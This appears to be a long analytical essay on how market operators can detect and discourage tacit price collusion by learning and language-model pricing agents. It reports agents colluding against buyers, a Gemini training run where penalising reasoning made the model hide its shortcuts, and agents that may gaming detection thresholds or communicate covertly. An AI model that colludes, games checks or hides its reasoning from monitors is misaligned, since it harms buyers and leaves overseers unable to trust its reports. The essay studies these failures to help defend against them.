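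The audit measures calibrated regret. Let pₜ be the seller's price in round t, c its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A replacement rule σ changes one price into another, for example €85 wherever the seller charged €90. Over T rounds,

regret = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ) ]

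Suppose a power producer with costs of €50 a megawatt-hour always charges €90 and sells 50 megawatt-hours a round, for a profit of €2,000. At €85 it would have sold 70 and earned €2,450. If €85 was the most profitable price, the producer's regret is €450 a round. It cannot argue in its defence that rivals would have retaliated later, because the calculation holds their prices fixed. The result is the same whether the agents learned to react to each other or made the same choice independently. The two copies of GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Fish and colleagues should fail this test, since each could have earned more in the short run by charging less.

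The replacement rule treats each price separately because sellers can have good reasons to vary their prices together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher during the week. A simpler test would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned at one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller with private information about its buyers could pass that test while coordinating. It could offer a low price to buyers who would not pay more and charge everyone else the coordinated price.

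The auditor needs the price and quantity sold in each round, a plausible range for the seller's cost, and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose among its possible prices. Nobody observes what the seller would have sold at a price it did not charge, but the auditor can use the probabilities to estimate those sales if the algorithm occasionally tries other prices at random. The original audit requires the algorithm to have some chance of choosing each possible price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement but makes the assumption least favorable to the seller about prices the seller never tried, so the seller has to provide enough evidence to pass.

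Auction operators hold all the bids and can rerun an auction with one bid changed, so they may not need the probabilities. The operator of an online shop's marketplace would have to estimate how many customers a lower price would have attracted. *Refined* warns that the audit requires a great deal of data, which makes it more suitable for markets with frequent trades than for infrequent purchases, such as a city's yearly bridge contract.

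A seller passes the audit if its regret is low for at least one cost in the plausible range. Hartline and colleagues call this "plausible non-collusion", which is weaker than proof of innocence. If the producer's costs were €75 instead of €50, it would earn €750 at a price of €90 and only €700 at €85, so its regret would be zero. An operator that accepts any cost up to €80 would pass the producer, while one that knows costs cannot exceed €70 would still find regret of €50. In the simulations in *Refined*, Q-learning sellers with prices above the competitive level failed when the auditor had a narrow cost range but passed when the range was wide. The audit is most useful where operators already have cost estimates, as in American power markets.

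A seller that uses its own market power, like the wind farm that holds back electricity, can also pass the audit, because it is doing what is best for itself whatever its rivals do. The audit therefore complements the pivotal supplier test but cannot replace it.

An algorithm can fail the audit without any coordination, because bad design can also cause high regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the definition covers both algorithms that make statistical mistakes and those that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies its rival's last move. *Refined* argues that this is acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a firm has no sensible reason to use a bad one. That may be fair to a large trading company, but it is harsh on the owner of a single battery who follows a simple rule and earns less than they could.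 For that owner, a failed audit should lead to questions rather than a penalty.

Honest bids are noisy, and noise itself produces regret. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, an audit lenient enough to pass ordinary noisy bidders also passed the joint conduct they studied. They have not proved that this holds in general, but the result is a reason not to treat a passed audit as clearing a group of agents.

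The audit still has a practical advantage over a rule that agents must be independent. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that, in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms cannot use all the information available to them without generating information that is valuable to the players. They conclude that a ban on every implicit exchange of information would rule out algorithms that compete well. An operator can more reasonably require an agent to respond to its market than forbid it to learn anything from its rivals' prices.

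### What agents write

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. These notes could provide evidence that prices cannot, such as a statement that undercutting would start a price war. Reid and colleagues imagine a marketplace where such notes expose tacit collusion, and the agents' owners must then inform the operator and withdraw the agents. The notes in the experiment by Fish and colleagues suggest that this kind of detection could work, at least with agents that have no reason to hide anything.

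The firms that run the agents hold these logs, and the company that supplies the model may have copies. Because successful collusion benefits those firms, Reid and colleagues want the marketplace's agreement to require them to monitor their agents and share the results. They also propose that each firm sign its records cryptographically and that participants keep them in a shared log that reveals later changes. A signature commits the firm to its account but does not prove the account is true.

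Penalising the content of a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning uninformative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in a training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before.

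This small run did not produce a released model, and it concerned shortcuts rather than prices, but the lesson probably applies to pricing too. If an operator suspended every agent that wrote about avoiding a price war, software vendors would have a reason to train or instruct their agents not to write about it, and the agents might keep prices just as high. Even before the penalty had any effect, Google's model did not mention about one in nine of the shortcuts it took, so a log that does not mention coordination is weak evidence that there was none.

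An operator would do better to require firms to keep the logs, and to request them when prices or bids already look suspicious. This would also expose less confidential material, since a log may contain a firm's forecasts, costs and instructions. The operator could use the logs to direct further inquiry but base any penalty on what the agent did in the market.

An operator can monitor messages between agents more easily if it provides the channel, but the agents may be able to communicate covertly, so an innocuous message log does not rule out coordination.

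### Counting independent decision-makers

The Ethereum data contain five pairs of identities that bid almost identically, with correlations of up to 0.992, and rarely displace each other as the highest bidder. A screen for coordination would flag these pairs first, but each pair belongs to a single operator, which may lawfully use several identities.

Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to tell a conspiracy from shared ownership. Using one day of data, they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the measure of concentration used earlier for PJM, from how often each bidder led the auction. Grouping the 40 bidding identities into 23 operators raised the index from 655, equivalent to a market with about 15 equal bidders, to 2,277, equivalent to one with four or five.

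The count depends on good ownership records. Similar bids can help find links missing from them, and in this data they identified most pairs with a known common operator, but there were only 24 such pairs, from six operators. Grouping bidders by behaviour alone raised the index by 42 to 143 percent, depending on the settings. One version split one operator's identities into different groups and merged two operators with separate ownership labels.

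An exchange or procurement platform can get better records than an outside researcher because it can ask participants for them when they join. It can then count several accounts with one owner as a single participant, and it should do the same for rivals that use the same bidder.

Treating rivals that merely use the same language model as one bidder would probably greatly exaggerate concentration. With a correlation of 0.053, the formula for forecasters would count ten such agents as 6.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, which is typical of Ethereum identities that share an operator, it would count them as only 1.1. The formula was not designed for bids, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The marketplace operator should record which agents share a model and check how similarly they actually bid.

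### Registering agents and disclosing their models

To count decision-makers, an operator needs to know who is behind each agent. Registration would link every agent to an account and to a principal whose identity the operator has verified. Without this link, one firm could enter a market as several apparently independent agents, or a suspended agent could return under a new name, both of which Reid and colleagues warn about.

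The register should also include the software vendor and the underlying model. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can observe which models other firms use unless the marketplace's agreement requires disclosure. The date of each change would be especially useful. If a firm switches models and its bids stop tracking those of a rival that kept the old one, the shared model probably explains the earlier similarity. If the bids stay just as close, the operator has more reason to look for a common bidder or coordination.

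Knowing which model each participant uses is of limited help in detecting coordination. If twenty participants chose suppliers in line with the combined 84 percent market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the three were equally popular, about 45 of the 190 possible pairs would share one of them, which is too common to be suspicious. Some participants may also not know which model their vendor uses, or the vendor may switch between several. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of correlation across a population of agents, and its comparison of weak and capable models suggests that such audits would find similarities that a list of suppliers misses.

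The operator of an anonymous power exchange should keep the register confidential and share it only with regulators. Reid and colleagues want any counterparty to be able to check which principal an agent belongs to, but sellers that know whose agent they face, and which model it runs on, can predict its reactions more easily, which could help them to coordinate. Where participants need some assurance about each other, an agent could use what Reid and colleagues call selective disclosure to prove one fact without revealing the details behind it. For example, it could prove that it belongs to a verified member without naming the member.

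Confidentiality does not remove all privacy risks. A leak would expose commercial strategies, and an operator that also trades or sells its own software could misuse what it learns about competitors. A register of the apps ride-hailing drivers use would record how individual drivers work. An operator could reasonably ask an app's developer to register once instead of collecting details from each driver, but it would still need a way to tell which trips the app had accepted or refused.

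Registration also raises the cost of entering a market. Suppose the paperwork, signed logs and audits cost a firm €5,000 a year. A firm that trades a million megawatt-hours would pay half a cent per megawatt-hour, but one that trades 1,000 would pay €5, about ninety times Nord Pool's day-ahead trading fee. If small firms then bought agents from the few vendors that handle compliance for their customers, the rule would increase the number of rivals with the same software. An operator could limit this effect by asking small participants only for their owner, vendor and model, and requiring detailed records from large participants and from vendors that serve many competitors.

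## Market rules that make coordination harder

Besides using registers, audits and screens to find coordination, an operator can write rules that make it less profitable. These rules can work even if the operator never learns which agents share a model or whether anyone broke the law. Most of them either increase what a seller gains by cutting its price or make it harder for rivals to punish the cut.

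### When a price cut pays

Suppose two equal sellers charge the monopoly price and share a profit of €100 a day. If one undercuts slightly, it earns almost all of the €100 each day until the other notices, which happens with probability q per day. After that, they compete and neither makes a profit. As before, the discount factor δ is the weight a seller gives to the next day's profit.

A seller that never cuts its price earns 50 + 50δ + 50δ² and so on, which adds up to 50 / (1 − δ). Let V be the value of undercutting. The seller earns 100 today, and with probability 1 − q it is in the same position tomorrow:

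V = 100 + δ(1 − q)V, so V = 100 / (1 − δ(1 − q))

Coordination lasts only if 50 / (1 − δ) is at least as large as V, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

Under the condition of Keppo and colleagues, applied to sellers that split a monopoly profit and earn nothing once they compete, n sellers can keep the price up only if their daily discount factor, the weight they put on tomorrow's profit relative to today's, is at least (n − 1) / (n − 1 + q). Here q is the chance that rivals notice a price cut on a given day. With two sellers, the threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices at once and 0.8 if it notices one day in four. With five sellers, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.94. Hidden or delayed prices lower q, so only more patient sellers can keep the price up.

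These thresholds are hard to meet in practice. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, a seller in a daily market has a discount factor of about 0.9999. For undercutting to be profitable, q, the rival's daily chance of noticing, would have to be below about 1 in 7,500, which means the rival would take about twenty years on average to notice. Hiding prices therefore helps mainly against agents that are impatient for some other reason, for example because their owners judge them by this month's profit. A rival may also notice an undercut from its own lost sales. With two sellers, a day without sales strongly suggests an undercut, but with dozens of sellers and changing demand it could have many other causes.

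Learning agents' behavior does not necessarily match the condition either. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) simulated two platforms that used Q-learning to set prices for both buyers and sellers. More patience generally led to more collusion, but some collusion remained even at very low discount factors. The condition is therefore more useful for judging whether a rule makes coordination easier or harder than for predicting the point at which coordination stops.

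### Sealed bids and later results

In a live auction, suppliers see an undercut immediately and can answer it within seconds. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open auctions also let bidders signal their intentions. In a sealed tender, rivals learn of an undercut only when the buyer announces the result. But honest suppliers also can't learn from each other's offers, which would help them when the cost of the work is uncertain. Sealed offers did little to stop the Ticino road builders from colluding, because they met every week and would have noticed if a firm other than the one they had agreed on had won.

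The operator can delay the results, publish only totals, or leave out the names. Suppose rivals notice an undercut only when the operator publishes prices, L days later. The undercutter then earns €100 a day for L days, and coordination lasts only if δ^L is at least one half. With a 30-day delay, δ must be at least 0.977.

Restricting market data also deprives honest participants and the public of useful information. A company considering building a battery needs past prices to judge whether it would be profitable, and the public needs tender results to detect corruption. A power exchange can reduce the harm by delaying publication only of individual firms' offers. It should still publish news of plant outages promptly, because traders need it to respond to real scarcity.

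Operators can also restrict what participants announce. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which container shipping companies had publicly signalled planned price increases. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but did not fine them. A marketplace could adopt the same rule for announcements on its own pages.

### Random closing, matching, allocation and audits

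A random closing time makes it risky to post an offer that one does not intend to honor. Suppose a live auction lets suppliers revise their offers, and one of them threatens a rival by briefly offering €50,000 for work that would cost it €90,000. If the offer stands for six seconds of the last minute, and the auction is equally likely to end at any moment in that minute, the supplier has a 1 in 10 chance of losing €40,000, so the threat costs it €4,000 on average. But an honest supplier that receives a new quote from a subcontractor in the last minute may be too late to use it.

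Random closing could make tacit coordination easier. When bidding ends at a fixed time, a supplier can undercut its rivals in the last second and leave them no time to respond. With a random end, it has to undercut earlier to be sure of getting its offer in, and an agent that answers every undercut may then have time to do so. Some stock exchanges use random closing to deter manipulation, but nobody seems to have published a test of it with learning agents.

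Random matching makes punishment harder because sellers meet different rivals each time. If a platform pairs twenty suppliers at random for each round of tenders, an undercutter has only a 1 in 19 chance of facing the same rival in the next round. Idowu and colleagues suggest combining this with pseudonyms that change over time, so that agents cannot recognise each other. (The operator would still know who they were.)

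Random matching splits the market into smaller groups, so a contract can go to a more expensive supplier. Suppose four suppliers have costs of €40,000, €50,000, €80,000 and €90,000, and two buyers each need one contract. If all four compete for both contracts, the two cheapest win. If the platform pairs them at random, there is a 1 in 3 chance that the two cheapest compete for the same contract, and the other contract then goes to a supplier that needs at least €80,000. Random matching is not possible in a day-ahead power auction, where all offers enter one pool. Evidence on how it affects pricing agents is also lacking, and copies of one model might set similar prices regardless of which competitors they are matched with.

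Random allocation means drawing lots among acceptable offers. This disrupts a cartel that chooses the winner in advance, but it also reduces the reward for undercutting, because the lowest offer no longer wins for certain, and the buyer sometimes pays more than necessary. Kudva and colleagues point out that when a seller sets a price and draws lots among everyone who bids above it, colluders can improve their chances by adding bids. A group competing with five honest bidders for one item has a 1 in 6 chance of winning with one bid but a 1 in 2 chance with five. The auction Kudva and colleagues propose first separates suspected colluders from the other bidders, then draws lots only within groups.

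Random audits make it harder for an agent to behave well only when somebody is watching. If coordination earns a firm €1,000 a day and the exchange audits the firm on one day in fifty, the penalty must be at least €50,000 to cancel the expected gain, or €100,000 if half the audits miss the coordination. At that rate, honest firms also have to supply records about seven times a year. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors also replay past rounds under changed conditions, such as without messages between agents, to see whether the coordination persists. They argue for random audits but don't measure how much the audits deter coordination.

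### Deciding which offers buyers see

An online marketplace such as Amazon often has several sellers for one product and highlights a single offer in a "Buy Box". A prominence rule determines which offers buyers see first, or at all. It can make a price cut more valuable by bringing more customers to the seller who makes it.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, analysed two such rules. The simple one shows buyers only the cheapest few sellers. Competing sellers then cut prices to cost in order to be shown. Buyers have fewer products to choose from but still gain overall, provided the platform shows more than about 37 percent of the sellers. If the sellers coordinate and the platform shows only one of them, full coordination lasts only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, the earlier threshold for n sellers with q equal to 1. Sellers patient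 enough to meet this threshold can keep coordinating. Their prices fall somewhat, but not enough to compensate buyers for the smaller choice.

The dynamic rule also protects a seller from retaliation after it cuts its price. The cheapest seller becomes the only one shown, and remains so as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is €25, and two sellers with costs of €50 a unit both charge €90 and together sell 100 units a day, so each earns €2,000 a day. One seller cuts its price to €89, becomes the only one shown, then lowers its price to €75 and stays there. To displace it, the rival would have to charge less than €50 and sell at a loss. The first seller can therefore earn €2,500 a day indefinitely, more than the €2,000 it earned by coordinating, so even a very patient seller would rather cut its price. With a margin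 of €15, it would be safe only at €65 and would earn €1,500 a day, so patient sellers could still coordinate.

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers with a discount factor of 0.95, in the same kind of market that Fish and colleagues later used for language models. Without a prominence rule, the average price was $1.68, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.92. The table shows how the rules changed prices and consumer surplus, which measures what buyers gain from low prices and a wide choice. "Similar products" refers to a second version of the market, in which buyers cared less about differences between products.

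| Change compared with no rule, in the experiments of Johnson and colleagues | More distinct products | Similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule: consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule: price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic rule: consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |

The figures for the dynamic rule are for its best settings, in which 96 or 99 percent of buyers saw only one seller and the rest saw both. When all buyers saw only one, much of the benefit disappeared, because the hidden seller sold nothing at a wide range of prices and so could not learn that a lower price would help. In a tougher test, Johnson and colleagues applied the rules to 70 percent of buyers and varied how fast the software learned and how long it experimented. When the products were more distinct, consumer surplus rose in 13 percent of these variations under the simple rule and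 in 68 percent under the dynamic one. With three sellers, it rose in none under the simple rule and in 98 percent under the dynamic one.

The dynamic rule worked better when the software could detect which seller currently had the protected position. Consumer surplus then rose by up to 50 percent for the more distinct products, so a platform that adopts such a rule should explain it to sellers. If the margin is too wide, the protected seller's income hardly depends on its price, and in the experiments prices rose again. A wide margin would also make it difficult for a cheaper newcomer to enter.

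Idowu and colleagues describe a related proposal by Banerjee, in which the platform guarantees the income of the first seller to abandon a high price if the others punish it by cutting their own prices. In theory, the guarantee makes all the sellers cut their prices at once, and the platform never has to pay. But agents might learn to take turns coordinating and defecting to collect the money.

A platform can also use software to find the rule. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to set a price threshold above which the platform hides a seller. The software tried a rule, let two Q-learning sellers adapt to it for 50,000 rounds, and measured consumer surplus. After 50 million rounds of training, its rules brought consumer surplus close to its maximum and well above its level under either of Johnson and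 colleagues' rules. Both sellers stayed visible and charged the lowest profitable price available to them. The software did about as well without access to the sellers' internal data.

But the learned rules were in effect price caps, and like the offer caps in American power markets, they depend on costs. Brero and colleagues trained the software with costs of $1, then raised them to $1.38 or $1.67. With a single fixed threshold, consumer surplus fell to zero because no seller could profitably charge a price the platform would show. A threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices worked much better, provided the training had included random prices. Brero and colleagues also cite Abada and Lambin, who tried using a learning regulator to reduce collusion in a simulated electricity market and found that it left welfare lower than the collusion itself did.

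### Auction format and what losing bidders learn

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents bid in steps of 0.05 for an item worth 1 to each of them. They ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. The agents learned to bid competitively in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was only 0.24.

Second-price and first-price auctions produce different results because of what happens after one agent outbids the other. The loser starts trying other bids. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment does not depend on its own bid, so the winner has no reason to bid less. In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by bidding just one step more than the loser, so its bid drifts back down and the two agents often converge on a low bid. Adding a third bidder raised revenue but did not eliminate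 the effect.

When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their agents the lowest bid that would have won, bids in first-price auctions rose to competitive levels. Google began giving buyers this information when it switched to first-price auctions. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 until one moves to 0.40 and the other follows. An agent that learns only from the results of its own bids keeps its old, favourable estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.30 and eventually tries it again. An agent that also receives the lowest winning bid can calculate that 0.30 would now lose, and it lowers the estimate.

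This seems to contradict the advice to disclose less. It also differs from the simulations by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in which less detailed data about rivals' bids raised the seller's revenue in search auctions. This may be partly because Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents kept no record of earlier auctions, so they had no basis for punishing rivals. For agents that do keep such records, the lowest winning bid can also reveal that a bidder has stopped coordinating. An exchange could privately tell each bidder what it would have had to bid to win, without saying who won, but this only partly avoids the problem.

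Switching to second-price auctions has drawbacks too. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the low revenue in first-price auctions depends on specific versions of Q-learning with identical agents, and that second-price auctions are usually the greater concern in research on collusion. Banchio and Skrzypacz themselves note that, in theory, bidders who see only who won can take turns winning more easily in a second-price auction. An agency bidding for two clients can also lower the price in a second-price auction by withdrawing one bid, without risking the loss of the item. An exchange should therefore determine whether its main problem is separate learning agents or bidders that represent several clients before it changes the format.

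### Do the results hold for language-model agents?

Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made Q-learning agents compete, but it was not enough for language models. In the auction experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agents received this information after each round, and some still underbid, depending on the wording of their instructions. Because all the agents received the information, the experiments do not show whether it helped.

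Showing only the cheapest offer does not reliably prevent high prices either. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) studied a market with a Buy Box in which two sellers with no costs chose prices from 2 to 10. Each seller designed a pricing rule in advance, and the two rules then took turns changing their prices over 50 rounds. Language models capable of step-by-step reasoning reached substantially higher prices than human participants did, mostly by choosing tit-for-tat. Models without this ability often chose to undercut, and their prices were low.

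Tit-for-tat works here because retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable over time. At a price of 10, each seller wins half the time and earns 5 a round on average. A seller that cuts to 9 earns 9 until its rival's next turn, a gain of 4. The rival then matches the cut and both earn 4.5, so the gain is gone after eight more rounds. Johnson and colleagues' simple rule has the same weakness against patient sellers. Their dynamic rule is meant to prevent this kind of retaliation, but there seems to be no published test of it with language models.

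Hillenbrand and colleagues also found that human participants set higher prices with most versions of the pricing tool that imitated features of commercial tools, such as warnings about price wars. The highest average price came from a version that offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. A marketplace that gives its sellers a pricing tool would lose little by leaving out such warnings and presets.

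Adding a seller had the largest effect on prices in experiments by Garra, who used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the profit-focused instructions from Fish and colleagues. The average price was $1.73 without any intervention. A warning in the instructions that somebody was monitoring the market reduced it to $1.58. A third seller that set random prices around $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, reduced it to $1.33. An extra seller also increases ordinary competition, but $1.33 is below even the $1.38 that Garra calculated as the competitive price with three sellers. Each result comes from only seven runs with one model.

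There is some theoretical support for this. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025), N sellers offer the same product and the cheapest gets all the demand. One seller then stops using its agent and follows a simple "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. If this seller was earning no more than the median, the average market price falls to at most

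(ln N + 1) / N

of the highest possible price. That is 52 percent with five sellers and 33 percent with ten. If the agents can recognise the switch and adapt to it, however, the price can stay high however many sellers there are. Collina and colleagues assume that buyers always choose the cheapest offer, so their figures don't apply directly to products that differ.

This gives operators a reason to keep entry fees low, technical requirements simple and the market open to people who trade by hand. Kudva and colleagues prove a similar result for auctions with truthful pricing. They show that adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders restores expected welfare to at least its level in the original market without collusion. But rule changes cannot add a new power plant to a market, and a seller that sets prices at random may not survive outside a simulation.

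### Slowing, fining or suspending a flagged agent

Since many flags are false, the operator's first response should place little burden on an honest participant. The operator can ask the principal for the agent's logs, its instructions and the date of its last update. Idowu and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny after a weak flag, then restrictions on communication and finally sanctions as the evidence gets stronger.

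A rate limit is a milder restriction than a suspension. If a flagged agent may change its price only once an hour, a rival that undercuts it can keep the extra sales for up to an hour. The limit weakens the agent's ability to punish the rival, but it also prevents the agent from quickly undercutting others. An honest battery owner whose agent was flagged would be stuck with an old price after a new wind forecast, so the operator should let flagged agents cancel their offers at any time.

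Circuit breakers pause the whole market when prices move too far or too fast. They suit a runaway reaction between agents, and Idowu and colleagues want people to be able to freeze a market in such a case. Tacit coordination tends to keep prices steady, so it would rarely trigger a breaker. Even if it did, the agents would still have their learned strategies when trading resumed. A pause can also be expensive for honest traders, especially on an intraday power market, where a member whose plant has just failed needs to buy replacement power before delivery.

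For a penalty to deter, its expected cost must be at least as large as the gain from coordination. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this as

p · S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, S the expected loss from it, and Δπ the extra profit from coordination. They tested such a system in a simulated market where two language-model agents decided how much to produce of two goods. The agents could coordinate by each specialising in one good. The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in identical and in mixed pairs.

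The rules were in a public "governance graph", a machine-readable list of each firm's possible states and the events that move it between them. A firm starts as active and can then receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension, with ways back to good standing. A program with fixed thresholds looked for signs such as unusual specialisation. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with no governance at all and with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

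| Condition, 90 runs each (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.1 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban only | 3.0 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.8 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Asking a firm to add such a ban to its agent's instructions is therefore a weak remedy. The governance graph reduced the average grade for all six pairs of models.

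It did so through frequent punishment, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. At least one of these occurred in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents evidently did not just read the rules and comply. The grades use the same two measures that the detection program watched, specialisation and concentration, so the agents may have learned to avoid these particular signs. The results do not show how much buyers saved. Total profit fell by 16 percent, but some of that may be the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds. They did not test how often the system would fine firms that really compete.

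That omission matters in a real market. Suppose a firm earns €1,000 a round when competing and €1,300 when coordinating. A fine of 35 percent of one round's profit is €455, which deters the firm only if it expects to be fined in at least 66 percent of the rounds in which it coordinates. With a fine of 100 percent, that threshold falls to 23 percent. But if the screen wrongly flags honest firms in one round out of ten, the larger fine costs an honest firm a tenth of its profit. High automatic fines are hard to justify unless the screen is very accurate or a person checks each case first.

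Garra tested a penalty that grows with the harm. It is based on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which fixed fines do not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that rise with the overcharge do. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that their profits were lower. Their average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51, close to the competitive $1.47. With the instructions that mention lower prices, however, agents whose average price was below the competitive level still lost 1.6 percent of their profit to penalties, presumably because some prices rose above that level for a time. An operator would also have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate exactly.

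Suspending a firm can reduce competition when there are few sellers. In the governance experiment, a suspended firm produced nothing, which gave its only competitor a temporary monopoly. On a power exchange, suspending a large producer could raise prices more than the coordination did. The operator could instead suspend only the firm's software and let a person place its orders.

A suspended agent can also return under a new identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can change 1 percent of a model's parameters and deploy the result as a new agent with a clean record, and that there is no agreed standard for how different a model must be to count as new. An operator can largely avoid this question by applying the suspension to the principal, provided its register of agents is reliable. The principal may still set up another company. A deposit that participants forfeit for serious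 breaches would make this more expensive, but it would also discourage small newcomers, whose entry makes coordination harder.

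## When the operator profits from coordination

An operator may know how to make coordination unprofitable and still prefer not to. Its motive depends on whether buyers or sellers coordinate. A search engine earns less from its ad space when an agency lowers rival advertisers' bids, so it has a reason to look for this coordination, but an operator may earn more when sellers coordinate.

Suppose a marketplace takes 10 percent of every sale, and its sellers together sell 100 units at €10. The operator earns €100. If the sellers coordinate on a price of €12 and sell 90 units, the operator earns €108. If sales fall to 80 units, it earns only €96.

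### How the fee shapes the motive

Operators also charge sellers in other ways. Suppose a product costs €50 to make, and the number of units sold is 150 minus the price in euros. Competition brings the price down to €60. A full cartel would charge €100, which gives the sellers their highest joint profit, and weaker coordination might lead to €75. Before allowing for any effect of the fee on prices, the operator earns:

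| Price | Units sold | With 10% of revenue | With €6 per unit | With 10% of sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60 (competition) | 90 | €540 | €540 | €90 |
| €75 (weak coordination) | 75 | €563 | €450 | €188 |
| €100 (full cartel) | 50 | €500 | €300 | €250 |

An operator that charges a fee per unit has a reason to want competition, while one that takes a share of profit has a reason to want a cartel. An operator that takes a share of revenue earns slightly more from weak coordination than from competition, but it earns least from a cartel, because the sellers save €50 in costs on every unit they don't sell and the operator saves nothing.

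A platform can therefore profit from breaking up a cartel. In the published version of their work on prominence rules, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) investigate whether rewarding price cuts with more exposure can raise the platform's own payoff as well as consumer surplus. In the earlier version, the platform's gain depends on how it charges, and the platform can also lose. If very patient sellers keep colluding even though the platform shows only the cheapest offers, total revenue and consumer surplus both fall.

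Most operators have several sources of income. A fixed listing fee does not change when prices rise, but higher profits may attract more sellers who pay it. Advertising income works more like a share of profit. A seller with a margin of €25 can pay more for an ad than one with a margin of €10, so part of what sellers gain from coordination may go to the operator through the ad auction. But high prices drive buyers away over time. In the table, weak coordination raises the commission by about 4 percent, so a lasting loss of about 4 percent of buyers would cancel the gain.

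Power exchanges gain or lose little from coordination. Nord Pool's fee per megawatt-hour does not rise with the price, and households and factories use only a little less power when it becomes more expensive. Exchanges therefore have little financial reason to look for coordination. They may even lose business by doing so, if large members move to a competing exchange that monitors them less closely.

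### How a platform can protect high prices

A platform's ranking software can penalize price cuts even if nobody designed it to. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud) simulates a platform that learns which products to show prominently while sellers' algorithms learn to set prices. The platform prevented collusion when its fee was based on quantity, but when it took a share of profit, it gave less prominence to sellers that undercut their rivals. *Platforms and Algorithmic Pricing* (Courthoud, 2021) describes the incentives from a revenue fee as ambiguous, which is consistent with the table.

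*Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) describes how an operator's software can discourage price cuts even when the operator's fee is a share of revenue. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see a product buy it at €12, so revenue per viewer is €1.20. One seller cuts its price to €11, and 10.5 percent of viewers buy. Revenue per viewer falls to €1.16, so software that maximises revenue shows other sellers' products instead. The seller loses customers and goes back to €12. If 12 percent had bought, revenue per viewer would have risen to €1.32 and the seller would have gained exposure. In the paper's simulations with three sellers, prices could reach collusive levels and stay there. The paper concludes that regulators should not blame such prices only on sellers and their software vendors.

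The size of the fee matters too. Eisfeld (2025), in *Seller Collusion in Two-Sided Markets*, models two sellers on a monopoly platform and finds that a higher fee per unit makes collusion easier to sustain. Suppose 100 buyers would each pay up to €100 for a product that costs €40 to make, and the two sellers' versions differ somewhat. With numbers that fit the model, the sellers earn:

| Each seller's profit | No fee | Fee of €20 per unit |
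|---|---|---|
| Both collude at €100 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| One undercuts | €4,000 (at €80) | €2,250 (at €90) |
| Both compete | €1,000 (at €60) | €1,000 (at €80) |
| Patience needed to keep colluding (δ) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

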